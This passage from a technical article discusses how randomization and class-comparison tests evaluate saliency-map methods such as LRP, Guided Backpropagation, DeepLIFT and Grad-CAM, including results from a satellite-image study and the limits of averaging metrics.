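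Randomizing the top layers changes only the relevance that enters the lower layers, where mixing then removes most of that change. The map still depends on the weights of the lower layers, because they determine the values that both explanations approach. Guided Backpropagation keeps the signs of the weights and discards negative signals only at the ReLU units, so the example doesn't describe it exactly.

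This account fits the results for both layer orders, since the maps from LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation changed noticeably only in bottom-up order. It challenges the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that these maps don't depend on the weights at all. But it supports the more important criticism that they do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

The efficient test cannot detect this fault because it compares the trained network with one in which every layer is random, including the lower layers that these maps do depend on. A method whose maps didn't depend on the classifier at all could still get a high score if randomizing the lower layers made its maps more disordered. Despite its flaws, the top-down test is better suited to revealing insensitivity to the top layers.

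Comparing maps for different classes is more direct, and Klotz and colleagues found that it can disagree sharply with the efficient test. On Five Billion Pixels, DeepLIFT had the best score on the efficient test, 0.69, but tied with LRP for the lowest score in the class comparison, 0.29. Its maps for two classes were therefore much alike, even though their complexity changed greatly under randomization.

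Some of that similarity may be legitimate because, as Klotz and colleagues note, a region of one land type can be relevant to two classes. The class comparison also uses SSIM and gave the random map the highest score on every dataset, so a high score alone proves nothing. The study did not include Guided Backpropagation, so it shows only that a high score on the efficient test is compatible with weak class sensitivity.

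How much this fault matters to a user depends on the image. In a photograph of a single dog, a map that marks the dog for every class may still point to the right pixels, but in a photograph of a dog and a cat, such a map cannot show which animal led the network to predict "dog". The ImageNet occlusion test does little to separate these cases because one object often dominates the picture.

### How recent studies choose

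Hedström and colleagues advise against judging explanations by any single metric. Klotz and colleagues put similar advice into practice. They grouped their ten metrics into five categories, such as faithfulness and robustness, chose the metric with the best meta-consistency score in each, and averaged the normalized results. They used the efficient test for the randomization category. Grad-CAM ranked first, and they recommend it as a general starting point for satellite images, partly because it is fast. It took 0.12 seconds to produce a map, while LIME took 28.63 seconds.

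Averaging scores across tests makes the choice of method less dependent on the faults of any one test, but a strong result in one category can offset a serious failure in another. A method whose maps don't depend on the model's weights could still rank first if its maps are stable, simple and well placed on the object. Using the randomization test as a pass-or-fail check before averaging would prevent this if the experimenter sets the threshold in advance.
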